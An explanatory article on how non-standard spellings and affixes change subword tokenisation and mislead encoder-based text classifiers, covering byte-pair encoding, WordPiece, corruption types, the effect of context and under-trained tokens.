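# How unfamiliar subword tokens from non-standard spellings and affixes mislead text classifiers

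## How a text classifier turns spelling into tokens and a label

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Classifiers can catch spam, score reviews as positive or negative, and flag abusive comments. Most receive text as *tokens* rather than letters. A program called a *tokeniser* first cuts the text into these tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words with their own entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word in its usual spelling usually has its own entry, but a word with a typing error, dialect spelling or unusual ending usually doesn't, so the tokeniser builds it from smaller entries, some of which belong to quite different words. Because the classifier receives only these pieces, they can push it towards a label that the text does not support.

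The tokeniser passes its tokens to an *encoder*, a neural network that turns the sequence into vectors (long lists of numbers), and a small final layer turns the vectors into a label. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the encoder that most later ones build on. Large generative models can also classify text, but they cost more to run. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) still calls encoders the workhorse of production language processing, and discusses BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3, ModernBERT, mmBERT and Ettin. It quotes scores on GLUE, a standard collection of English sentence-level tasks, of 88.1 for the base-sized DeBERTaV3, 86.4 for RoBERTa and 84.7 for BERT. Ettin is a set of encoders and generative models with matched shapes and training data. According to *NeoMME* (2026), its encoders were better at classification.

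Newer models often reuse an older model's tokeniser. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) note in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, the paper that introduced ModernBERT, that most recent encoders had reused BERT's tokeniser. The English encoder that Shtopko and colleagues trained in 2026 uses DeBERTaV3's tokeniser, which has 128,100 entries. An experiment on a 2018 tokeniser can therefore be relevant to much newer models.

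### Building the vocabulary

*Byte-pair encoding* began as a compression method, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure first splits every word in a corpus into single characters plus an end-of-word mark. It then repeatedly counts all adjacent pairs of symbols and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, until it has made a preset number of merges.

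Their sample program has a corpus of four words: *low* (5 times), *lower* (2), *newest* (6) and *widest* (3). No pair is more frequent than `e`–`s`, which occurs nine times, six in *newest* and three in *widest*. The tokeniser therefore learns `es` first, then `est`, then `est` with the end mark attached. The sequence `l`–`o`–`w` is next, with seven occurrences, and two more merges produce `low`. To split a new word, the tokeniser breaks it into characters and replays the merges in the order it learned them. The word *lowest*, which was not in the corpus, becomes `low`, `est`. The misspelling *lowset* becomes `low`, `s`, `e`, `t`, because no merge joined an `s` to a following `e`.

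A spelling absent from the corpus used to fit a tokeniser can never become a token of its own, as Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) point out in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*. They fitted tokenisers on about 1.5 billion words each of biomedical abstracts, Wikipedia, Twitter and a mixed collection, expecting the Twitter vocabulary to have more room for spelling variants than the biomedical one.

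*WordPiece*, the method behind BERT's tokeniser, also builds its vocabulary by merging. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) explains that WordPiece picks merges by how much they raise the likelihood of the corpus, while byte-pair encoding picks them by raw frequency. The larger practical difference is in how WordPiece splits a word.

### Cutting a word

*Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule for splitting a word into tokens. The tokeniser takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, removes it, and repeats this on the remainder until nothing is left. Entries that continue a word start with `##`, so *johanson* may become `johan`, `##son`.

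The example below shows what happens to *charming*, and to the same word with two letters swapped, with a toy vocabulary of ten entries: `c`, `ch`, `charm`, `##a`, `##h`, `##ing`, `##m`, `##r`, `##ram` and `##s`.

| Step | *charming* | *chraming* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `charm` matches, *ing* remains | `ch` matches, *raming* remains |
| 2 | `##ing` matches, nothing remains | `##ram` matches, *ing* remains |
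| 3 | | `##ing` matches, nothing remains |
| Result | `charm`, `##ing` | `ch`, `##ram`, `##ing` |

The swap replaced the one token that carried the word's meaning with a meaningless `ch` and the fragment `##ram`. Although `##ram` looks like the word `ram`, the two are separate entries with separate vectors, so what `##ram` contributes depends on the words it appeared in during training. The rule is also greedy, so once the tokeniser has taken `ch`, it does not go back to check whether another split would work better.

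Real vocabularies behave the same way. *We're Calling an Intervention* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2024) reports that BERT keeps *coffee* as a single token but splits *cofee* into `co`, `fe`, `e`. Wegmann and colleagues give the example of *doing*, which might be one token, while *doin* might be split into `do`, `in`, so that dropping a letter adds what looks like a preposition. They suggest that such splits may help a classifier that has to tell authors or dialects apart, because a token then separates the ending *in* from *ing*. The split is a disadvantage for a classifier that should respond only to meaning.

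WordPiece replaces a whole word with a single unknown token if it cannot match every part of the word. With the toy vocabulary, `charm` matches the start of *charmed*, but no entry covers *ed* or even *e*, so the entire word becomes the same unknown token as every other word WordPiece cannot finish. This rarely happens to ordinary English misspellings in BERT, because its vocabulary has entries for single letters; Srivastava and Chiang could force its tokeniser down to `b`, `o`, `o`, `t`, `s`. Unknown tokens come instead from characters outside the vocabulary. For the 50,008-entry tokeniser of the smaller Polish ModernBERT models, *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) reports the higher unknown rates mainly in social-media and other user-written text. Byte-level tokenisers such as RoBERTa's avoid unknown tokens because they can represent any character with the bytes that encode it.

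A classifier can lose accuracy on unfamiliar input even when its tokeniser never produces an unknown token. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, replaced content words with emoji in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs that a classifier labels by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. ELECTRA-small, which uses WordPiece, received at least one unknown token in 93.6% of the altered examples, and its accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.9%. RoBERTa-large received none, but its tokens per word rose from 1.153 to 1.346 and its accuracy fell by almost as much, from 93.1% to 85.1%. When Aluguvelly turned the emoji back into words before tokenisation, ELECTRA recovered to 88.7%, so nearly all of its loss came from the form of the input rather than from emoji being vaguer than words.

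### From tokens to a label

Each vocabulary entry has a number, and the number points to a row in a table of learned vectors. In BERT, the input for the token $t_i$ at position $i$ is a sum,

$$x_i = e_{t_i} + p_i + s_i,$$

in which $e_{t_i}$ is the token's vector, $p_i$ a vector for the position, and $s_i$ a vector that tells a first sentence from a second. Nothing in this sum records how the token is spelled. As *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) puts it, BERT has no direct access to the internal structure of words. For the encoder, `coffee` and the sequence `co`, `fe`, `e` start out as unrelated as any other vectors in the table, and whatever link exists between them has to come from training.

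The encoder passes these vectors through a stack of layers (12 in the base version of BERT). Each layer updates the vector at every position with information from the other positions. In *a cup of cofee*, the neighbouring words may therefore supply much of the meaning lost when *cofee* was split into fragments.

A classifier needs one vector for the whole text, and the step that produces it goes by the name of *pooling*. BERT places a special marker in front of every text and uses the final vector at that position, $h_0$. Other systems average the final vectors of all tokens, in which case *cofee* puts three vectors into the average where *coffee* would have put one. The last layer multiplies the pooled vector by a matrix with one row per label:

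$$z = W h_0 + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

The scores $z_k$ are the *logits*, and the second formula, the *softmax*, turns them into probabilities that sum to one. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) uses this design, with ModernBERT-large as the encoder and five sentiment grades as the labels.

The formula also shows when a misspelling matters. Let $h_0$ be the pooled vector of the correctly spelled text and $h_0'$ that of the misspelled one. The gap between the logits of two labels $a$ and $b$ then changes by

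$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot(h_0' - h_0),$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of $W$ for the two labels. A large displacement at right angles to $w_a - w_b$ changes nothing in the choice between them, and a small one along it can decide a close case. Suppose "positive" leads "negative" by 1.0, which gives it a probability of 0.73. If the fragments shift the gap by 1.5 the wrong way, "positive" drops to 0.38 and the label flips. The softmax has no output for an unreadable word. It divides the whole probability among the labels whatever the tokens were.

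### Two rounds of training, and what counts as standard

The classifier learns its parameters in two rounds of training. In *pre-training*, the encoder learns from plain text without labels. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in each sequence, hid most of them, and trained BERT to predict the originals from the context, using 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of Wikipedia. In *fine-tuning*, they added the matrix $W$ and trained the whole model further on labelled examples of one task. Fine-tuning uses far less data. The sentiment task in GLUE has about 67,000 labelled examples, and another task has 2,500.

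For a model trained this way, the standard spelling of a word is the one that appears most often in the training corpus. That spelling gets a vocabulary entry and a well-trained vector. A dictionary would accept both *color* and *colour*, but Srivastava and Chiang treat the pair as spelling variation, as they do *going to* and *gonna*, and say that the line between standard and nonstandard often depends on context. BERT learned the spelling of novels and encyclopaedia articles. ModernBERT trained on 2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing, which must contain many typing errors, but any one misspelling is still rare next to the usual form. The labelled data narrow the range of spellings further. Wegmann and colleagues describe GLUE, for example, as mostly Standard American English.

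### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* when it differs from the model's training data. For tokens, the term can describe three situations, which require different checks.

A token may be rare in pre-training. For BERT models trained from scratch on Wikipedia, *Typoglycemia under the Hood* found that a small group of tokens occurs very often and the vast majority seldom. Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and the intermediate tokens also take up vocabulary entries. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that final segmentations rarely use some of them. Sennrich and colleagues give the example of `safeguar`, which had always merged into `safeguard` in their training text. Someone who leaves off the last letter could produce a symbol that the model has never trained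 on. They observed no such symbol in their tests, though these used news text, where dropped letters are scarce. Such an entry is an under-trained token, with a vector close to its arbitrary starting values.

A token may instead be common in pre-training but absent from the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning adjusts the vectors of the tokens in its own examples and leaves the rest of the table mostly unchanged, but it also changes the layers above, which process every input. Aluguvelly tested something close to this by adding a phrase such as *deadass*, *tbh* or *no cap* to the second sentence of each SNLI pair. None of the phrases occurs in the fine-tuning data or changes whether the second sentence follows from the first. ELECTRA-small fell from 89.1% to 80.2%, and RoBERTa-large from 93.1% to 89.8%. The errors leaned towards contradiction, with ELECTRA giving that label to 14% of the pairs in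 which the second sentence does follow, compared with 4% in the emoji version. Aluguvelly describes the phrases as fully in-vocabulary because they yield no unknown tokens, but that only shows that every piece has an entry. A tokeniser may still cut *deadass* in two, so the experiment probably mixes absent tokens with unfamiliar combinations.

Finally, a word may be split into familiar tokens in an unfamiliar sequence, which is the usual result of a misspelling. `co`, `fe` and `e` all occur in many other words, so a check on token frequencies would not flag them, but the model has seldom or never seen them in a row as the name of a drink. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of generative language models with different tokenisers, found that tokenisers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors such as *doctro* for *doctor*. One wrong character replaces the whole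 token when *doctor* is a single token, but leaves some tokens unchanged when the tokeniser already splits the word into small pieces.

### Two sources of a spurious signal

An unfamiliar sequence could simply leave the classifier with less information. The more troublesome case is a *spurious signal*, a feature of the input that moves the predicted label although it has no bearing on the right one. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give a formal definition for training data: an attribute $a$ and a label $y$ form a spurious correlation if

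$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y).$$

Taken literally, this formula would also flag the word *excellent* in positive reviews. Someone has to judge separately whether the attribute is irrelevant.

A correlation in the data also does not prove that a model uses it. In MNLI, another large set of sentence pairs, the word *never* is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, but Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this alone does not show what BERT does with the word. They test a suspect feature by editing it out, keeping the meaning, and measuring how far the probability of the associated label falls. Of ten features that correlated with a label in MNLI, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data, the same test found no feature that the model exploited.

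When a word has a non-standard spelling, a classifier can pick up a signal from the fragments themselves. Srivastava and Chiang observe that short tokens occur in many more contexts than long ones and take on other meanings there. Their example is *buskin*, a correctly spelled old word for a boot, which BERT's tokeniser splits into `bus` and `kin`. If a topic classifier then leans towards the transport label, the cause is the segmentation and the associations `bus` acquired in pre-training. This can happen even if the labelled data contains no odd spellings. Srivastava and Chiang had their models fill in hidden words rather than assign labels, so their results bear on how well a model copes with altered words but don't measure how often a stray fragment changes a label.

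The signal can also come from the labels. If the complaints in a training set came from phones and the praise came from a web form with a spelling checker, *dont* without its apostrophe would be good evidence of a complaint. The classifier would learn this link during fine-tuning even if *dont* were a single, frequent, well-trained token. Ravuru and Srivastava's formula describes this case but not that of *buskin*. The remedies also differ, because adding praise that contains *dont* would weaken its link with complaints but would not change the effect of `bus` in *buskin*. A misspelled word can carry both signals, and a wrong predicted label alone does not show which one caused the error.

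## What a misspelling does to the token sequence

If a writer drops one *f* from *coffee*, the other five letters stay in order, but BERT's tokenizer no longer produces its single token for the word. Counting the changed tokens is easier than establishing how much the change matters to a classifier, because some tokens carry far more of a word's meaning than others.

### Counting the changed tokens

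The *Levenshtein distance* between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It usually compares words letter by letter. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, applied it to tokens and divided by the length of the clean sequence:

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{Lev}\big(T(x),\,T(x')\big)}{|T(x)|},$$

where $T(x)$ is the list of token numbers for the clean text and $T(x')$ the list for the altered text. Suppose *a cup of coffee* takes four tokens, one per word. Writing *cofee* substitutes `co` for `coffee` and inserts `fe` and `e`, which makes three operations and a distance of 0.75. Deleting *coffee* takes one operation and gives 0.25. By this measure, misspelling the word changes the sequence three times as much as leaving it out.

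Tao and colleagues compared five tokenisers under character noise, which replaced each character with a random one with probability 0.1, and word noise, which removed each word with probability 0.1. For a WordPiece tokeniser, the distance between the original and noisy token sequences was 0.72 under character noise and 0.09 under word noise. Character noise altered the sequence more than word noise for all five tokenisers, from 6.2 times as much for Qwen2.5's byte-pair tokeniser to 9.8 times as much for one built with SentencePiece, another common method.

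Much of that ratio arises because character noise affects more words than word deletion does. At a 10% character error rate, a five-letter word has no errors with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so about four words in ten contain an error, while the other procedure deletes only one in ten. The gap is smaller for a single edit. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7. These single-edit figures are better for ordinary misspellings, since misspelled words mostly contain one error.

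*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the number of new tokens divided by the number of tokens in the clean text. At the same perturbation rate, keyboard typos produced two to three times as many new tokens as filler words with the tokenisers of four generative models.

Two further experiments by Tao and colleagues suggest that re-segmentation causes much of the harm. In the first, they kept the share of corrupted characters fixed but grouped the errors into blocks. The distance fell from 0.73 for scattered single characters to 0.36 for blocks of twelve, and different models' responses to the noise became more alike. In the second, they used the same recipe to train three subword encoders and CANINE, an encoder whose tokens are single characters, so one wrong letter changes only one token. With 10% of characters corrupted, CANINE kept 70% of its clean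 score on a sentence-similarity test, while the subword encoders kept 49% to 55%. All four did about equally well when words were missing.

### The CoLeS probe

The token distance treats all tokens alike, so losing `charm` from *charming* counts the same as losing `##ing`. *Noisy Text Data* (2020), an early paper on BERT, shows why this matters with two examples. BERT's tokeniser splits *communicates* into `communicate` and `##s`, whose vectors can be combined into something close to the right meaning. It splits *natuee*, a misspelling of *nature*, into `nat`, `##ue` and `##e`, and the paper argues that these vectors cannot be combined in this way.

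Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, turned this observation into a test, the Contrastive Lexical Semantic (CoLeS) probe. Let $S$ be the tokens of the correct word and $\tilde{S}$ those of the misspelled one. Both are multisets, so a token that occurs twice counts twice. Three sets then describe the change:

$$O = S \cap \tilde{S}, \qquad M = S - O, \qquad A = \tilde{S} - O.$$

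The overlap set $O$ contains the tokens that remain after the misspelling, the missing set $M$ those that disappear, and the additive set $A$ the new ones. For *charming* and *chraming* in the previous section's toy vocabulary, $O$ contains `##ing`, $M$ contains `charm`, and $A$ contains `ch` and `##ram`. Li and colleagues sort misspellings by which of these sets are empty.

| Type | Condition | Example | Survives | Disappears | New |
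|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | $O$ empty, one token in $M$ | *tasty* → *taaasty* | | `tasty` | `ta`, `aa`, `sty` |
| Complete | $O$ empty, several tokens in $M$ | *stun* → *stunn* | | `s`, `tun` | `stu`, `nn` |
| Partial | none of the sets empty | *effectiveness* → *efeectiveness* | `iveness` | `effect` | `efe`, `ect` |
| Additive, inside the word | $M$ empty | *insubstantial* → *insuubstantial* | `ins`, `ub`, `stan`, `tial` | | `u` |
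| Additive, at the end | $M$ empty | *hilarious* → *hilariousss* | `hil`, `ario`, `us` | | `s`, `s` |
| Missing | $A$ empty | *insubstantial* → *insstantial* | `ins`, `stan`, `tial` | `ub` | |

The name "intact" is confusing, since nothing survives in that case. It refers to the correct word, which the tokeniser had kept whole.

The same misspelling can be a different type of corruption in different models. Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024), in *Semantics or spelling?*, changed the second *n* of *contenders* to an *l*. GPT-2 has a single token for *contenders* and splits *contelders* into `cont`, `e`, `ld`, `ers`, so the corruption is "intact". BERT splits *contenders* into `contender` and `s`, and *contelders* into `con`, `tel`, `ders`, so the corruption is "complete".

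Li and colleagues took adjectives from a list of positive and negative words and altered them in two ways. For typos, they swapped two letters or replaced one with its neighbour on the keyboard, making one edit per word and sparing the first and last letters. For lengthened words, they searched 1.6 million tweets for forms such as *amazinggggg*. They then gave each word, alone, to versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) fine-tuned on the sentiment task in GLUE. They counted only words that the classifier had labelled correctly in standard spelling, so accuracy before the change is 1 by construction. The results for BERT were:

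| | Intact | Complete | Partial | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of typos | 36% | 14% | 49% | 0% |
| Share of lengthened words | 70% | 2% | 6% | 22% |
| Accuracy, all altered words | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy, typos only | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.79 | |
| Accuracy, lengthened words only | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Similarity to the correct word's vector | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

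An accuracy of 0.56 is not much better than guessing between two labels. The average accuracy across typo types, weighted by the share of each type, is about 0.69, so a single typo made BERT mislabel roughly three in ten of the adjectives it had previously labelled correctly.

The typos produced no additive corruption because they swapped or replaced letters, which doesn't change the length of a word. If all the original tokens survived, their letters would fill the whole word and leave none for an extra token. A typo that adds a letter can leave room for one. *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives the example *robustnesss*, which BERT's tokeniser splits into `robust`, `##ness`, `##s`.

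The 0.91 for additive corruption therefore comes entirely from lengthened words, while the 0.80 for partial corruption comes mostly from typos. Among lengthened words, partial corruption did just as well as additive corruption, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.91 may only reflect the different mix of typos and lengthened words. The gap between words that kept at least one original token and words that kept none is better supported, because it appears for both typos and lengthened words.

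The size of the surviving token also seems to matter. In the cases Li and colleagues examined by hand, BERT-style models did well when a long piece of the word survived, such as `upset` from *upsetting*, while short pieces tended to help little.

New fragments can lower accuracy even when every original token survives. BERT's accuracy was 0.91 when the extra fragments were at the end of the word and 0.74 when they were inside it. The same comparison gave 0.94 and 0.82 for ALBERT, and 1.00 and 0.95 for RoBERTa. Lower accuracy for insertions inside the word is plausible, since they separate tokens that normally appear together, but the size of the difference is uncertain. These insertions made up about 2% of ALBERT's lengthened words, 1% of RoBERTa's and, after rounding, 0% of BERT's, so the comparison must rest on very few examples.

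Repeating a fragment had a clearer effect. *Amazinggggg* gains the fragment `gg` twice and *amazinggggggg* three times. Li and colleagues found 23 words with at least three lengthened versions that differed only in how often one fragment occurred. For 17 of them, ranking the versions by the number of fragments gave the same order as ranking them by similarity to the correct word.

They did not test missing corruption, which occurs only when a writer leaves out whole tokens and keeps the rest unchanged. A search for abbreviations in tweets found it in about 0.5% of cases, and most of those were forms that few readers could decipher, such as *unst* for *unsteady*.

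#### Similarity and accuracy can disagree

The similarity figures are *cosines* between two vectors, which equal 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Li and colleagues averaged the token vectors of any word split into several tokens. As a baseline, they compared each correct word with *the*, which gave a similarity of 0.69 in BERT. Under partial corruption, a misspelled adjective scored 0.58, so it was less similar to the correct adjective than *the* was. BERT still gave the right label in 80% of these cases.

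Both can be true because a vector can move a long way without changing the predicted label, as follows from the earlier formula for the gap between two logits. With RoBERTa, too, the intact cases had a lower similarity than the complete ones (0.54 against 0.66) but a higher accuracy (0.66 against 0.60). A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that a misspelling will change a label.

All these results are for adjectives with no sentence around them. This makes it easy to see what the fragments contribute, but a classifier given a whole review can also use the neighbouring words.

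### How much context repairs

Matthews and colleagues measured how surrounding words affect a misspelled word's vector. They took 68,725 words of more than three letters from Wikipedia text and replaced one random letter in each. They compared the final-layer vectors of the original and edited words in BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, GPT-2 and BLOOM, first in isolation and then inside the same 100 words of text. A few extreme components can dominate cosine similarity, so they also computed the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order of the components.

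Without context, words that were a single token before editing had Spearman correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5 with their edited forms. With 100 words of context, the average was about 0.5. Context helped BERT and XLNet noticeably but barely helped RoBERTa, BLOOM and the larger versions of GPT-2. Words that were already split into many tokens before editing had correlations close to 1.0.

Averaging probably explains part of the advantage of long words. A wrong letter in a six-token word may spoil one or two tokens, and averaging those with the rest hides much of the change. A single-token word has no other tokens to average in. Single-token words made up over a third of the English words in the test data, and they must make up a larger share of running text, because tokenisers give the most frequent words their own tokens.

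Matthews and colleagues show that a long context often fails to restore a word's original vector after one character is changed. They also conclude that the change removes 40% to 60% of the word's semantic identity, but this treats a correlation between vectors as a percentage of meaning. The measurement doesn't support that reading, because a word's vector also reflects its spelling, grammar and position, and the test doesn't separate these from its meaning.

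Two French encoders, CamemBERT and FlauBERT, give similar results on naturally occurring errors. In *Evaluating Tokenizers Impact on OOVs Representation with Transformers Models*, Benamar, Grouin and colleagues (2022) drew 100 misspelled words each from legal texts, old medical journals with scanning errors, and customer emails to an electricity company. In CamemBERT, the average cosine similarity between the misspelled and correct words was 0.19 for the legal texts, 0.39 for the journals and 0.27 for the emails. In FlauBERT, the figures were 0.15, 0.37 and 0.34.

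### Why the number of fragments is a poor guide

A misspelling changes a word's letters and usually splits it into more tokens. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in Llama2-7B, a generative model. They randomly split single-token words into two to five pieces without changing any letters, so *cats* might become `ca` and `ts`. They then checked at each layer whether the last piece's vector was closest to the original word's entry in the vector table. At the best layer, it was for more than 80% of the words. When they added a typo, it was for only about 40%.

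Llama2-7B can therefore reassemble most words from unfamiliar pieces if the letters are right. Wrong letters cause a further loss that the extra tokens alone don't explain, although the typos may also have split words more awkwardly than the random splitting did.

#### Split words with correct spelling

Rare words offer another way to study splitting without misspelling. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) paired words from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges word senses in a hierarchy. For each pair, they compared the cosine between the words' vectors with a similarity score based on the words' places in the hierarchy. Each vector was an average over ten sentences. A higher rank correlation between the two measures means the vectors capture the words' meanings better.

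| BERT, rank correlation | Neither word split | One word split | Both words split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one sense | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Verbs with one sense | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Nouns with several senses | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Verbs with several senses | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Split words were often represented worse than unsplit ones, except for nouns with several senses. Split words are also rarer, so Garí Soler and colleagues repeated the test on words of similar frequency and found the same pattern. For nouns with one sense, the correlation fell from 0.52 when neither word was split to 0.44 when both were, but for nouns with several senses it rose slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41.

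Splitting words into more pieces did not reliably produce worse vectors either. Among pairs of one-sense nouns that BERT's tokeniser had split, pairs with a total of five tokens or fewer scored 0.37, and pairs with more scored 0.49. Where the tokeniser cuts a word may matter more. Pairs in which it had kept the root of each word whole usually did better than pairs with a broken root, as in *saltshaker*, which BERT's tokeniser cuts into `salts`, `##hak`, `##er`. BERT's results were mixed, however, and for one-sense nouns, pairs with a broken root did better when both words were split.

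In the same experiments, two split words tended to have a higher cosine similarity than two whole words, although the reference scores had the same distribution. Comparing a whole word with its fragments, as in intact corruption, may therefore not give cosines on the same scale as comparing two split words. This could explain some of the very low similarity that Li and colleagues found for intact corruption.

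#### Equal counts, unequal damage

Two ways of splitting a word into the same number of tokens can have very different effects. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split *advanced* in two ways for Llama2-7B. After `ad`, `vanced`, the model predicted much the same next words as after the whole word, such as *technology*. After `advance`, `d`, it predicted *raft* and *iet*, as if the *d* had begun *draft* or *diet*. The second split kept the longer and more meaningful piece, *advance*, so keeping a long stem intact does not always preserve the word's meaning.

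Busigin and Pinter traced the difference to the first few layers of the network. The *attention* mechanism, which passes information between positions, carries a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one. A second component at the last position then combines that signal with the last piece's vector. Whether this recovers the word depends on both pieces. `po`, `or` produced a vector close to that of *poor* (a cosine of 0.91), while `err`, `or` reached only 0.48 for *error*, though the second token is the same. They found this process in all twelve generative models they tested. Those models process text from left to right, while BERT uses context from both directions, so the details may differ in a text classifier.

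Real misspellings of the same word can split into almost identical tokens. CamemBERT has a single token for *cordialement*, the French for "cordially". Benamar and colleagues found two customer misspellings, *dcordialement* and *ccordialement*, which its tokeniser splits into `d`, `cord`, `iale`, `ment` and `c`, `cord`, `iale`, `ment`. Both have four tokens, are the same token distance from the correct word, and count as intact corruption in the CoLeS scheme. Yet *dcordialement* was consistently closer to *cordialement*, which could not have been predicted from the segmentation. For the three words they examined in detail, closeness also did not differ clearly between errors at the start, in the middle and at the end.

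Token distance also understates the effect of missing words relative to misspelled ones. Tao and colleagues found that word edits moved the text's vector about three times as far as character edits at the same token distance, probably because deleting a word removes all its content, while the fragments of a misspelled word often preserve some of it.

In their other figures, the similarity score across nine encoders trained to compare sentences decayed at a rate of about 1.5 under word deletion and 5.7 to 8.7 under character noise, about four to six times as fast. As calculated above, character noise also affects about four times as many five-letter words as deletion does. By this rough comparison, one misspelled word lowered the score about as much as one missing word, or somewhat more, and far less than a comparison of token counts would suggest.

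Some misspellings don't increase the number of tokens. *TokSuite* gives the example of `teh`, which a tokeniser fitted to web text may keep as one token. Replacing `the` with `teh` then swaps one token for another without splitting the word. How well the encoder represents `teh` depends on how much it learned about that token in pre-training.

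## Tokens the model has hardly been trained on

An *under-trained token* is one that rarely or never appeared in the model's pre-training data. The encoder processes its vector like any other, so there is no visible error. In generative models, such tokens can cause garbled or invented output, so researchers also call them *glitch tokens*. The title of the main study, Land and Bartolo (2024), *Fishing for Magikarp*, alludes to `_SolidGoldMagikarp`, a token in GPT-2's vocabulary (the underscore stands for a space). GPT-J, a later model with the same vocabulary, can hardly reproduce this token when prompted to. Almost all the evidence on under-trained tokens comes from generative models, and very little from the encoders behind most text classifiers.

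### Entries with little or no training data

Developers usually fit the tokeniser before they train the model, often on a smaller and different collection of text. A string that is frequent in the tokeniser's text but missing from the model's gets a vocabulary entry but no training. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 7B share a tokeniser. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same collection as the tokeniser, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens among its 993 most suspicious entries. OLMo was trained on other data, and they confirmed 178. Models that use GPT-2's tokeniser show a similar pattern, with 49 and 67 confirmed tokens in two sizes of GPT-2, 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J. RoBERTa also uses GPT-2's vocabulary, so it may well have such entries, but Land and Bartolo tested no encoders.

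A single document can be enough to add a token to the vocabulary. In the tokeniser of StarCoder2, a model for program code, Land and Bartolo traced `Ostschwizertütsch` and several other dialect words to one file of solutions to a word game. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) fitted a code tokeniser and counted how many software projects contained each merge. Merges found in very few projects mostly produced under-trained tokens. But a few under-trained tokens, including `perty`, `verride` and `urrent`, came from merges found in many projects. These three look like pieces of *property*, *override* and *current*.

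These are *merge residues*, the same kind of entry as `safeguar` in the first section. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, give `_includ` as an example. It was frequent while the tokeniser was being fitted, but later merges turned nearly every occurrence into `_include`, `_including` or `_includes`. They look for residues with the ratio

$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2},$$

where $F_1$ is the number of times the token stands alone in a tokenised corpus and $F_2$ the number of times it has disappeared into a longer token. If `_includ` stood alone 50 times and inside longer tokens 9,950 times, $R$ would be 0.005.

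A low ratio also picks out useful pieces such as `re` and `ing`, so Sun and colleagues add a second test. They measure the *entropy*, or variety, of the tokens to the left and right of each candidate. Very few endings can follow `_includ`, but hundreds of pieces can follow `re`. Only tokens with a low ratio and little variety on at least one side count as residues. By this test, residues made up 4% (BLOOM) to 10% (Gemma 3) of the English entries in six tokenisers. These shares are rough, because they depend on hand-picked thresholds, and the paper gives the main one as 0.15 in one place and 0.25 in another.

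### A misspelling that produces a residue

Residues matter for misspellings because a typo can block the merge that normally absorbs them. Sun and colleagues give the example of *asssembly*. The correct spelling is a single token, but the misspelling splits into `ass` and `sembly`, and `sembly` is rare. The team altered 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, so that each contained a residue. They tested two Qwen-3 models with the original tokeniser and with LiteToken, which removes the residues and builds words from the remaining entries without retraining the model. They scored the answers with F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

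| | Qwen-3-8B | 8B with LiteToken | Qwen-3-32B | 32B with LiteToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on altered questions | 79.66 | 80.16 | 83.12 | 83.30 |
| Drop from unaltered questions | 1.78 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Implied F1 on unaltered questions | 81.44 | 80.98 | 84.10 | 83.59 |

LiteToken cut the drop by more than half in both models, but partly because the models did about half a point worse on the unaltered questions (see the last row, which adds the drop back to the score). On the altered questions, the smaller model gained only 0.50 points and the larger one 0.18. Most of the loss therefore remained after the residues were removed, even though the test used misspellings chosen to produce residues. Ordinary typos produce them less often, so LiteToken should help less with those.

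### What happens to a vector without updates

Training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token occurs in the input. Many developers also use *weight decay*, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero at every step. For a token that never occurs, decay is the only change:

$$e_t \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\, e_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a vector loses one part in 100,000 of its length per step, and after 300,000 steps it has about 5% left.

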